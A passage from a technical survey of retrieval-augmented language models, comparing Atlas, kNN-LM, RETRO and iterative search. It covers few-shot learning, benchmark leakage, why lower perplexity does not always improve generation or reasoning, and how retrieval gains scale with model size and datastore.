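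Suppose the correct output has a probability of 0.1 given passage A and 0.8 given passage B, but the retriever gives A a probability of 0.999 and B only 0.001. REALM's rule raises B's score by about 0.007, while perplexity distillation raises it by about 0.89, provided B is among the retrieved passages. In practice, Izacard and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between the four training methods, and they chose perplexity distillation partly because it was stable and needed little computation.

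Atlas learns a task by updating its weights on the labelled examples. For Natural Questions, Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned it for 30 steps with 32 examples each, or about 15 passes over the 64 questions. They trained the reader and the retriever's question encoder, and left the stored passage embeddings unchanged.

### Retrieval helped after practice in reading

The most informative experiment used a three-billion-parameter reader and 64 examples per task. The tasks were Natural Questions, FEVER (fact-checking) and Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation, scored by how many words a reply shares with a reference reply).

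| Version | Natural Questions | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 6.5 | 59.0 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| Retrieval added only at fine-tuning | 9.0 | 67.0 | 14.1 | 30.0 |
| Pre-trained with retrieval, retriever fixed | 39.9 | 72.4 | 14.3 | 42.2 |
| Pre-trained with retrieval, retriever also trained | 45.0 | 77.0 | 15.0 | 45.7 |

Adding retrieval only at fine-tuning raised the average by 3.5 points. Pre-training with retrieval as well raised it by a further 12 to 16 points, depending on how the retriever was trained. Most of that further gain appeared even when the retriever stayed fixed during pre-training. Izacard and colleagues infer that pre-training mainly teaches the reader model to use and combine retrieved text.

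Even fine-tuning on 1,024 examples did not make up for skipping pre-training with retrieval. The average was 34.2 without retrieval, 34.9 with retrieval added only at fine-tuning, and about 50 to 51 after pre-training with retrieval. Tens of thousands of examples can be enough, since other researchers had already trained small T5 readers to use passages well with the full Natural Questions training set.

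The gains varied widely between tasks. About two thirds of the total gain came from Natural Questions, where the model without retrieval answered almost no questions correctly, while results on the conversation task hardly improved. Fine-tuning on the 64 examples also improved retrieval. When Izacard and colleagues froze the retriever during fine-tuning, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 45.0% to 36.8%.

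"Few-shot gain" means something different for each system. In kNN-Prompt's four-example test, the model's weights stayed fixed, and the datastore and improved scoring together added about one point. Atlas, which had already been trained to use retrieved passages, learned a task from 64 examples much better than a similar model without passages, and this gain required both the datastore and the training.

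### The comparison with much larger models

The largest Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, searched 387 million passages from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. It scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 39.6% for PaLM (540 billion parameters), 35.5% for Chinchilla (70 billion) and 29.9% for GPT-3 (175 billion). However, Atlas was fine-tuned on the 64 examples, which changed its weights, while the other models read them in the prompt. The ablation suggests that fine-tuning alone does not explain Atlas's score, because the smaller model without retrieval was fine-tuned in the same way and scored 6.5%. The size of Atlas's lead over PaLM still depends on both retrieval and fine-tuning.

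A fairer comparison is with a large model that can also search. Izacard and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was given 50 passages from Google Search for each question and 15 examples in its prompt. It scored 38.4%, and Atlas scored 38.7% with the same examples and number of passages. Without search, Gopher scored 28.2%, even with 64 examples. It gained about ten points without any joint pre-training, but part of the gain came from generating many candidate answers and ranking them, which took 450 runs of the model per question. With a simpler ranking method, it scored 32.7%.

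The date of the datastore also affects the score. The Natural Questions queries all date from a short period, so some of the expected answers are correct only for that time. The expected answer to "when did ireland last beat england at twickenham" is 2018, although Ireland won there again in 2022. With 64 examples, Atlas scored 45.1% with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018 and 41.3% with one from December 2021, a difference of 3.8 points, which is larger than its 2.8-point lead over PaLM. Atlas achieved the 42.4% behind that lead with the 2021 copy and web pages, so the lead does not depend on a favourable date.

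### Exam questions and leaked answers

MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, allows a closer comparison between models with and without retrieval. Izacard and colleagues gave T5 models of three sizes extra pre-training on the same text and for the same number of steps as Atlas, but without retrieved passages. Each cell shows accuracy without retrieval, then with it.

| Training questions | 770 million parameters | 3 billion | 11 billion |
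|---|---|---|---|
| 5, a separate model per subject | 29.1% → 38.9% | 35.7% → 42.3% | 36.1% → 43.4% |
| 285, one model for all subjects | gain of 15.6 points | 40.0% → 48.7% | 43.5% → 56.4% |
| About 95,000, mostly from other tests | 42.4% → 56.3% | 50.4% → 59.9% | 54.0% → 65.8% |

Retrieval improved accuracy by 6.6 to 15.6 points across every size and setting. The gains did not shrink with more training data, so retrieval did more than substitute for labelled examples.

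As with kNN-Prompt, some of Atlas's headline accuracy came from better scoring. Atlas was biased towards certain answer letters, so Izacard and colleagues ran each question four times with the options under different letters and added up each option's probabilities. This raised the largest model's score from 36.8% to 47.1% with no training questions, and from 43.4% to 47.9% with five per subject. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five examples, so Atlas leads it by four points only with this correction. The table above uses uncorrected scores, so the correction did not contribute to the gains it shows.

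Retrieval also did not make up for Atlas's smaller size on this benchmark. With five examples per subject, Chinchilla scored 67.5% without retrieval, almost 20 points more than the corrected Atlas.

Because MMLU's questions come from real exams, a web datastore may contain them along with their answers. Izacard and colleagues looked for passages that contained an unbroken stretch of at least three quarters of a question, then checked the matches by hand. They estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked. When they removed suspect passages and ran the 285-question model again, its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.8%.

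They also read the passages behind 50 correct answers. In 26% of cases, a passage stated everything needed to answer, and in 44% the passages helped partly, for example by giving the context of a quotation. In one case, a passage contained the exact question and its answer. In the other 28%, they found nothing obviously useful, so the answers may have come from the model's weights or from lucky guesses.

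A search for shared wording can miss a leaked question that someone has rephrased. Leakage has also become a bigger problem now that models search the live web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages with the question's wording, and pages with both the question and its answer. Models without retrieval may also have memorised test questions during training. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in law but only 2.1 in history, and the drops tended to be larger in fields where more of the questions were on the web.

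Izacard and colleagues also tested the 285-question model without any passages from Common Crawl, the source of the web pages in which they had found leaks. It still scored 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for the model without retrieval, so at least 9.3 points of its 12.9-point gain did not require those pages.

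## Writing and reasoning: where lower perplexity does not carry over

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that a person has already written. When a model writes its own text, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next prediction. When it answers a question, only the words it picks count. A datastore can therefore lower perplexity without improving what a model writes or how well it reasons.

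### Writing with a datastore

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, used a small GPT-2 already trained on WikiText-103. Adding a datastore of the same text lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 passages from the validation and test articles, and had it write the next 150 with and without the datastore.

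| Measure | Better if | Without datastore | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (how closely the texts as a group resemble human ones) | Higher | 0.773 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity of the text according to GPT-3 | Lower | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| RankGen (how well the text fits the opening) | Higher | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Overlap with the names in the real continuation | Higher | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Repeated words | Lower | 0.57 | 0.53 |

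The results are mixed, and the small gain in MAUVE depended on how the model chose tokens. When it sampled from the 40 most probable tokens instead, adding the datastore lowered MAUVE from 0.807 to 0.793. TRIME, a variant trained to use retrieval, had a lower perplexity with its datastore than without it (15.5 compared with 17.0), but it scored slightly worse on every measure in the table except repetition.

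Three English teachers and editors then each compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred plain GPT-2 51% of the time and kNN-LM 49%, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. With 135 judgements, the margin of error is at least eight percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest preference. Both models made glaring errors. In GPT-2's text, a man born in 1584 was still alive in 1742, and in kNN-LM's, a northbound highway curved both northeast and northwest.

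### Why gains on some tokens are not enough

On the human-written continuations, the datastore raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the other 58%. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, it helped less than 40% of the time. Perplexity still fell because mixing limits how far a token's log-probability can fall (0.288 nats here) but not how far it can rise. The drop in perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 is an average gain of 0.161 nats per token. To produce that average, the tokens that improved must have gained an average of roughly 0.38 to 0.78 nats, depending on how much the others lost.

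Wang and colleagues suggest that in a long piece of writing, slightly worse predictions on most tokens cancel out the large gains on a few. The mixing formula makes this plausible. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to drawing from the neighbours' distribution a quarter of the time and from the base model's otherwise. In a 150-token continuation, about 37 tokens would come from the neighbours, although the main experiment excluded the least probable tokens, which changes the exact share. A bad set of neighbours raises perplexity only slightly in a test, because the model makes its next prediction from the human text, but during generation it can lead the model to write a wrong word and then have to continue from it.

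Some large reductions in perplexity also make little difference to a reader. Suppose the human author used an unusual verb, and the datastore raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.1. The log-probability improves by 4.6 nats, but a more common verb might have read just as well.

The retrieved neighbours also became less reliable as the generated text grew longer. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so a higher value means less certainty. The entropy of the kNN distribution rose faster than that of the base model, and the two distributions disagreed more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias, the mismatch between the human text a system learns from and the machine-written text it must continue. Every key in the datastore represents a human-written context, while the queries increasingly represent the model's own prose. The entropy measurements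 fit this explanation, but higher entropy alone doesn't show that a distribution has become worse.

kNN-LM did better in a later experiment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat continue WikiText-103 passages. Adding kNN-LM raised MAUVE from 58.8 to 82.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the real continuation, from 15.8 to 23.7. However, the datastore came from a full copy of Wikipedia, which probably included the articles that the model was continuing. The continuations also grew from 175 to 238 tokens on average, closer to the target of 256, which may account for part of the gain. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt raised word overlap much further, to 35.7, although MAUVE was lower than with kNN-LM, at 74.6.

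A fall in perplexity is a poor predictor of whether a datastore will improve writing, though the evidence does not rule out improvement in some cases.

### Small losses on knowledge and reasoning tasks

Geng and colleagues tested whether better prediction helps models answer questions. Their datastore had hardly changed the models' average accuracy on classification tasks, but it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text for all three models, for example from 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama-2. They then tried it on 11 tasks that require knowledge, common sense or calculation. Each cell below shows the score without the datastore, then with it.

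| Task | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2 → 22.5 | 23.6 → 24.0 | 20.6 → 20.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two facts) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.0 → 56.2 | 55.8 → 53.8 | 58.8 → 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 64.5 → 63.7 | 66.0 → 64.7 | 69.1 → 68.2 |
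| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 30.7 → 32.1 | 39.7 → 39.0 | 43.4 → 42.7 |

Across 11 tasks and three models, the score fell with kNN-LM in 27 of 33 comparisons and rose in five. The average change was −0.7 points for each Llama model and −0.3 for Mistral. Geng and colleagues say that kNN-LM hurts reasoning significantly, which seems too strong for differences of this size. Still, the direction is consistent, and the scores show no sign of the benefit one might have expected from the lower perplexity.

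A more suitable datastore did not fix the problem. A datastore of mathematics textbooks lowered Llama-2's perplexity on other textbooks from 7.90 to 7.23, but its score on the arithmetic problems still fell from 14.8 to 13.5. Tuning the mixing weight, λ, did not fix the problem either. Geng and colleagues started from 0.5 and searched for the λ that gave the highest probability to correct answers on OpenBookQA and HotpotQA, and the best value was close to zero.

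### When the right answer is among the neighbours

These losses could simply mean that the search failed to find the answers. To check this, Geng and colleagues ran an oracle test. They built a datastore from each benchmark's own training and test examples so that the correct answer was always one of the neighbours.

| Benchmark | Perplexity without datastore | Perplexity with oracle datastore | Score without datastore | Score with oracle datastore |
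|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Perplexity fell to a similar level on all three benchmarks, but the scores still differed. OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so the model only has to rank the right option above the others. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA it has to write the answer, and one wrong token early in the answer can spoil the rest. These two benchmarks are also scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and so penalises correct answers that use extra or different words. Some of the gap may therefore come from phrasing.

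A correct neighbour can also lose to a confident base model. *From Lookups to Lessons* gives the condition for a mixture to change the model's first choice. Let m be a token's probability under the base model and k its probability under the kNN distribution. If the base model prefers the wrong token, the mixture prefers the right one only when

λ (k_right − k_wrong) > (1 − λ) (m_wrong − m_right)

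Geng and colleagues considered λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.2, even if all the neighbours hold the right token, they can correct the base model's choice only if it gives the wrong token a probability less than 0.25 above that of the right one. If the gap is larger, perplexity still improves, but a model that picks the most probable token gives the same wrong answer.

A larger λ would let the neighbours correct more errors but also override more correct answers. *From Lookups to Lessons* counts both effects over 38,627 questions for the two networks that imitate a kNN search. MLP Memory corrected 633 of Mistral-7B's wrong answers and made 482 correct ones wrong. Memory Decoder corrected 124 and made 138 wrong.

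### Two facts, one token at a time

HotpotQA includes a question about which American character actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and had a guest role in Episode 8 of *Twin Peaks*. The base model correctly answered Don S. Davis without retrieval, but kNN-LM changed the answer to Michael Shanks.

Geng and colleagues print three neighbours, all from text about *Stargate SG-1*. One is a list of the first season's regular cast, cut off just before the name "Michael". The other two continue with "Christopher" and "Jack". Each is a sensible match for half of the question. Wikipedia also covers the *Twin Peaks* half, but in a different paragraph, and no retrieved entry connects the two halves.

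Finding both halves would not necessarily have helped, because the kNN formula adds up the weight for each token. Suppose half the weight goes to *Stargate* contexts, split 0.6 for "Michael", 0.3 for "Richard" and 0.1 for "Don". The other half goes to *Twin Peaks* contexts, split 0.8 for "Kyle" and 0.2 for "Don". The totals are 0.40 for "Kyle", 0.30 for "Michael" and 0.15 each for "Don" and "Richard". "Don" is the only name that meets both conditions, yet it ties for last place. Multiplying the two sets of weights would give every other name a score of zero, but kNN-LM has no step that requires a token to satisfy both contexts.

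Searching again at the next token does not solve this. kNN-LM always searches with the text so far, so it never runs a separate search for who appeared in the *Twin Peaks* episode. Once it has written "Michael", it searches for contexts that continue from that name. The base model may be able to combine the facts using its own weights, and its query vector could then lead to entries about Davis. In that case, the datastore would supply only a matching word, because the base model would already have done the reasoning.

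Other failures came from frequent words in similar contexts. For a question about a four-engine bomber, the base model correctly named the B-17. Two of the three neighbours shown continued "B-" with "25", and kNN-LM wrongly answered B-25. In a puzzle that required counting eleven musical instruments, the neighbours came from passages about scheduling and passwords, and kNN-LM answered ten. In both cases, the stored contexts were followed by the right kind of token but were unrelated to the question.

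### Reasoning over supplied statements

*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) compared kNN-LM with REALM and three models that read several retrieved statements together. All five had 220 to 270 million parameters. The main test used questions whose answers follow from several short statements. For example, a model can work out that Phobos is a moon by combining the facts that Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a planet and moons orbit planets.

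Retrieval was often the first step to fail. For a question about Phobos, a search based on similarity to the question tends to miss the statements that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets, because neither mentions Phobos. Even when the retrievers were given the number of statements to return, the best one found only 47% of the necessary statements, and REALM's found about 40%.

BehnamGhader and colleagues then supplied the necessary statements directly, so the models did not have to search for them. The three models that read statements together (Atlas, Flan-T5 and FiD, an earlier design that also encodes passages separately and combines them when writing the answer) improved as they received more statements, but REALM and kNN-LM did not. This fits their designs, since REALM takes its answer from one passage at a time and kNN-LM adds up the weights of retrieved examples for each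 possible next token. kNN-LM was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the others, it had not been trained to answer questions. But it also did worst on a fairer test, which only required giving a true sentence such as "Phobos is a kind of moon" a higher probability than false alternatives.

One of their examples is less convincing. REALM was asked what season Andy, who lives in the southern hemisphere, experiences in August, and it answered "in southern hemisphere", copying words from the wrong supplied statement. Another statement said that August falls in winter there, so the question could be answered without combining statements.

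Models that read statements together could also reason poorly. The largest Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 51.8% when it had to combine statements and 59.7% when a single statement gave the conclusion. Searching in several steps improved GPT-3.5's results but made Flan-T5's worse, because Flan-T5 could not write suitable follow-up queries.

### Reading passages and searching again

A model given passages as input can relate a name in one passage to the same name in another, so the objections to kNN-LM do not apply to retrieval in general. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 33 million Wikipedia passages. On HotpotQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat included the correct answer in 39.5% of its responses without retrieval, 40.2% with kNN-LM and 52.5% with three passages in its prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30.6%, 33.5% and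 44.1%. This is good evidence that retrieval helps with questions that need two facts, but adding passages to the prompt helped much more than kNN-LM's mixing of output probabilities.

Perplexity can also mislead for models that read passages. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, adding passages to Mistral-7B's prompt lowered the perplexity of the correct answers from 11.11 to 10.02, averaged over three question-answering benchmarks, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.0% to 24.5%. On HotpotQA, however, the passages improved both perplexity and F1.

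A single search may still miss one of the facts. Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *T-Search*, point out that some questions require finding a person or thing the question never names. Their system searches in up to five rounds. After each round, it keeps selected passages, a summary and a goal for the next round. For the actor question, a system like this could look up the guest cast of the *Twin Peaks* episode, then check which of those actors also appeared in *Stargate SG-1*.

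*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated search on 1,186 chemistry questions that require up to four steps. The system could search up to five times. After each search, the model wrote a partial answer, then either wrote a new query or finished. Average accuracy across 11 models was 37.2% without passages, 69.1% with all the necessary passages supplied at once, and 80.9% with repeated search.

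Models did better when they searched repeatedly than when they had the right passages from the start, largely because repeated search also made them write out their reasoning. Astaraki and colleagues checked this by giving three models all the necessary passages and asking them to reason step by step.

| Model | All passages supplied | Same passages, with written reasoning | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
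| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (standard) | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Written reasoning accounts for about 80% of the gain, and repeated search adds another three to four points. With repeated search, Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions it could not answer either unaided or with the passages supplied, but it got wrong about 11% that it had answered correctly with those passages.

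Finding the evidence is a larger obstacle on harder questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Given the whole question as a single query, the best retriever tested put only 14.5% of the necessary documents in its top five. GPT-4.1 answered only 35.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search with that retriever, but 93.5% when its prompt contained all the evidence. By contrast, kNN-LM scored below 50 in the oracle test on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, although it used Llama-3 8B, a much weaker model than GPT-4.1, and the questions were different.

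Models that searched more did better. GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question with the same retriever and answered 70.1% correctly. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model from low to high, its searches rose from about two per question to 24, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The extra reasoning may also have helped in other ways, so the searches may not explain the whole gain.

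By May 2026, even keyword search was enough for a strong model to do well. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave GPT-5.5 a tuned version of BM25, with tools for browsing long lists of results and opening documents. The model answered 83.1% of the same questions correctly. Its searches returned 94.7% of the necessary documents, but it saw excerpts from only 73.6% of them.

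*Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) compares several methods that search repeatedly. It reports large gains on many multi-step questions, but little or no benefit on single-step questions, where one fact is enough.

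## How the benefit changes with model size, training and datastore size

Retrieved text can give a model information that its training text lacked, such as a recent election result, or information that it was trained on but can't reliably recall. New information should stay useful at any model size, but retrieving training text might help less as models grow and retain more of it. kNN-LM did improve by retrieving from its own training text, but its base model was small.

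### RETRO and much larger models

RETRO (2021) raised hopes that a small model with a huge datastore could match a far larger one. For each 64-token chunk of its input, RETRO retrieves stored chunks with similar BERT embeddings, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its source. A small encoder turns this text into vectors, which the main network uses in every third layer from the sixth onwards to predict the next chunk.

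This step is chunked cross-attention. Let h be the network's vector for a token, and let Y be a matrix with one row for each retrieved token. The step computes

softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

where K, Q and V are learned matrices. The softmax gives each retrieved token a weight, and the result is a weighted average of the retrieved tokens' transformed vectors. Each chunk attends only to what the search found for the chunk before it, which keeps the cost proportional to the amount of retrieved text.

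Borgeaud and colleagues compared a RETRO model of 7.5 billion parameters with Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on the Pile, a set of test texts ranging from books to computer code. RETRO predicted the text better than either model on most test sets. Its advantage over a similar model without retrieval stayed roughly constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. Retrieval did not help with mathematics problems or chat logs, perhaps because the search found nothing useful.

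### How much of the gain was copying

Borgeaud and colleagues checked whether RETRO was just copying near-duplicates of the test text by looking only at chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with their nearest neighbours. RETRO still beat its baseline on these chunks, and they concluded that leaked test text explained only a modest part of the gain.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* by measuring overlap token by token. They rebuilt a 425-million-parameter RETRO with 52 billion tokens of text. For each test token, they found the longest run of words ending there that also appeared in the retrieved text. If the test text says "the capital is Paris" and a retrieved chunk contains "is Paris" but not "capital is Paris", the overlap at "Paris" is two.

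Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11%, with the largest reduction on computer code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%). Almost all of the improvement came from tokens that appeared in the retrieved text, while other tokens became slightly harder to predict on balance. At an overlap of five tokens, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. A limit of eight shared tokens therefore still allows a lot of copying.

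This is strong evidence that RETRO rarely used retrieved text to predict words that were not in it. The gain could still be useful, since looking up a name in a relevant passage also produces an overlapping token. The datastore was also only about 2.5% as large as the original.

Changing the search method gave further evidence of copying. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that a RETRO model had a perplexity of 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with an embedding search and 8.95 with BM25, the word-matching method. But on Natural Questions, RAG did much better with embeddings than with BM25. Shared wording seems to matter more for predicting text than for answering questions.

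Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, found the same contrast with a model that reads retrieved passages in its prompt. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens and used increasingly strict filters to remove documents that overlapped with the test text. The filters reduced the perplexity gain from retrieval but did not eliminate it, even when no retrieved document shared more than eight consecutive words with the test text. They made little difference to accuracy on Natural Questions.

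### Retrieving a model's own training data

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models still benefit from retrieving text they may already have seen in training. They trained five models on a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They used the same collection, about 1.2 trillion tokens, as the datastore. For each question, the system retrieved 100 passages and a second model reordered them by relevance.

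| Parameters | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Reported compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The compute multiplier is how many times more training computation a model without retrieval would need to reach the same score. To estimate it, Fang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores without retrieval:

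accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 (log₁₀ C − 22.39)))

Here C is the number of operations used in training, 0.25 is the score from guessing, and the curve levels off at 0.94, the estimated maximum. The 36.8-billion-parameter model used 1.74 × 10²³ operations and scored 77.8% with retrieval. The curve reaches that score at 7.35 × 10²³ operations, 4.2 times as many. The multiplier averaged 4.9 over the five models.

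Each model with retrieval beat the next larger model without it, so the table supports the general result without the curve. The trend in the multipliers is less certain. Each multiplier is a figure from the curve divided by the model's actual training computation, so it is distorted if the model scored above or below the curve. If both figures come from the curve, the multipliers are about 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9, the peak at 12.6 billion parameters disappears, and the decline nearly stops among the larger models.

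The gain from retrieval fell from about 12 percentage points in the smallest model to 5.5 in the largest, but retrieval removed about 23% of the errors at every size. Larger models gained fewer points because they made fewer errors without retrieval.

Most of the smallest model's gain came from text it had already seen in training. It had trained on only 147 billion tokens, so much of the datastore was new to it. When Fang and colleagues restricted the datastore to exactly the text the model had seen, it scored 58.6%, keeping about 83% of the gain from the full datastore.

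The datastore also contained some test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in their training data. Removing retrieved documents that shared long strings with the questions hardly changed the MMLU results. It reduced the gain on MATH-500, but the gain remained substantial.

### Retrieval, reranking and repeated sampling

Fang and colleagues then measured what each step adds, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In reranking, a model reads the question together with each passage and reorders the passages. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. A further step varied the passages between attempts.

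| Method | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sampling only | 75.3% | 55.9% | 31.4% | – |
| Retrieval | 76.6% | 56.7% | 33.2% | 65.7% |
| Retrieval and reranking | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% | 74.0% |
| Retrieval, reranking and repeated sampling | 81.0% | 64.3% | 36.1% | – |
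| The same, with varied passages | 82.1% | 64.4% | 36.8% | – |

On MMLU, retrieval with reranking alone added 6.1 points and sampling alone added 3.7. Together they added 9.4, nearly the sum of the two, so they seem to correct largely different errors.

Fang and colleagues estimate a compute multiplier of 11 for the whole method. Retrieval alone gives a multiplier of 2.8, and adding reranking raises it to 3.6. These figures are rough because the researchers applied the curve from the earlier models to Llama. The figures also include only training computation, and leave out the extra computation needed to search, read long prompts and answer repeatedly for each question.

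### A scaling law with an interaction

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) examines model size, training and datastore size together. It uses models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the open OLMo-2 design and trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The datastores held up to 20 tokens per model parameter. Some contained only text the model had not trained on, and others reused its training text. Each model read five retrieved passages before answering.

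The researchers summarised the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from these quantities:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C (N/10⁹)^(−δ) (D/(10N))^(−ζ) log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L is the perplexity of the correct answer, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. P(N, D) is the predicted perplexity without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the reduction from retrieval. C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

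The interaction term, which is the product of the N and D/N factors, makes the benefit of a given datastore depend on the model that uses it. If δ and ζ were both zero, every model would get the same reduction in perplexity. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less training per parameter gain more.

For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. With the same datastore and the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model one tenth the size would get about four times the reduction in perplexity. Training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens would make the reduction about 45% smaller. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks.

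The interaction improved predictions modestly. Average error on configurations left out of the fit was 9.2% with no retrieval term, 7.0% when the benefit was assumed to be the same for every model, and 6.3% with the interaction. Part of the pattern may also come from using raw perplexity. A fall from 20 to 18 counts four times as much as a fall from 5 to 4.5, though both are 10% reductions. Smaller models usually start with higher perplexities, so the same percentage reduction counts for more in them.

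### Old text and new text

For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text the model had already been trained on gave 72% to 92% of the median gain from retrieving text it had never seen. This range includes the 83% found for Fang and colleagues' smallest model, although that study used different training data and a different measure of success. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest in lightly trained models and approached zero as training per parameter increased.

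"Unseen" here means different pages from the same web collection, and those pages often repeat the same facts. A model may have read about the Moon landings on many other sites, for example. The small advantage of unseen pages is therefore weak evidence of how much a private document or a report of yesterday's events would help. RAG's test with world leaders, in which changing the Wikipedia index changed most of the answers, is better evidence for that kind of information.

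It is also unclear why old text helps. A model may have failed to store a fact, or may have stored it but be unable to use it for a particular question. Fang and colleagues found a larger average multiplier for science and mathematics subjects (6.2) than for the humanities (2.5). They suggest that, besides supplying facts, a longer input may give the model more room to process a question.

### More likely answers and more correct answers

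The pattern reversed for accuracy. When the researchers refitted the formula to error rates on six multiple-choice benchmarks, δ and ζ were negative on all six. Retrieval improved accuracy more for larger, better-trained models, although it improved the perplexity of the correct answer more for smaller, less-trained ones.

Both can be true because perplexity doesn't measure the probabilities of the competing answers. Suppose two models each answer a question with one right and one wrong option, and retrieval changes the probabilities as follows.

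| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.004 → 0.012 | Wrong → wrong |
| Large | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.11 | Wrong → right |

The retrieved passage makes the right answer four times as likely in the small model (a gain of 1.39 nats), but only about 1.3 times as likely in the large model (0.26 nats). In the small model, the passage also makes the wrong answer more likely, perhaps because both answers fit the topic, and the wrong answer remains more likely than the right one. The large model's smaller gain is enough to make it choose the right answer instead of the wrong one.

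The original experiments support this account. The researchers also fitted the formula to a score based on each answer's share of the total probability. On five of the six benchmarks, the result matched the accuracy pattern, so the reversal appears once the score includes the competing answers, before the model picks one.

Fang and colleagues found that the accuracy gains from retrieval shrank as models grew, so larger models do not always benefit more. The benefit also depends on the kind of question. Shao and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with relatively little training, and the better-trained OLMo models. Both gained from retrieval on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the model often only has to find the answer in a passage. On MMLU, OLMo gained consistently, but Pythia's accuracy stayed close to chance even at 12 billion parameters.

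One plausible explanation is that a model benefits from retrieval only if it is capable enough to use a passage and still makes errors that the passage can correct. On harder questions, very small models can't use the passage, and very good models have fewer errors left to correct. Most of the models in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* were small enough that their ability to use a passage mattered more than how many errors they had left.

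### When a larger datastore stops helping

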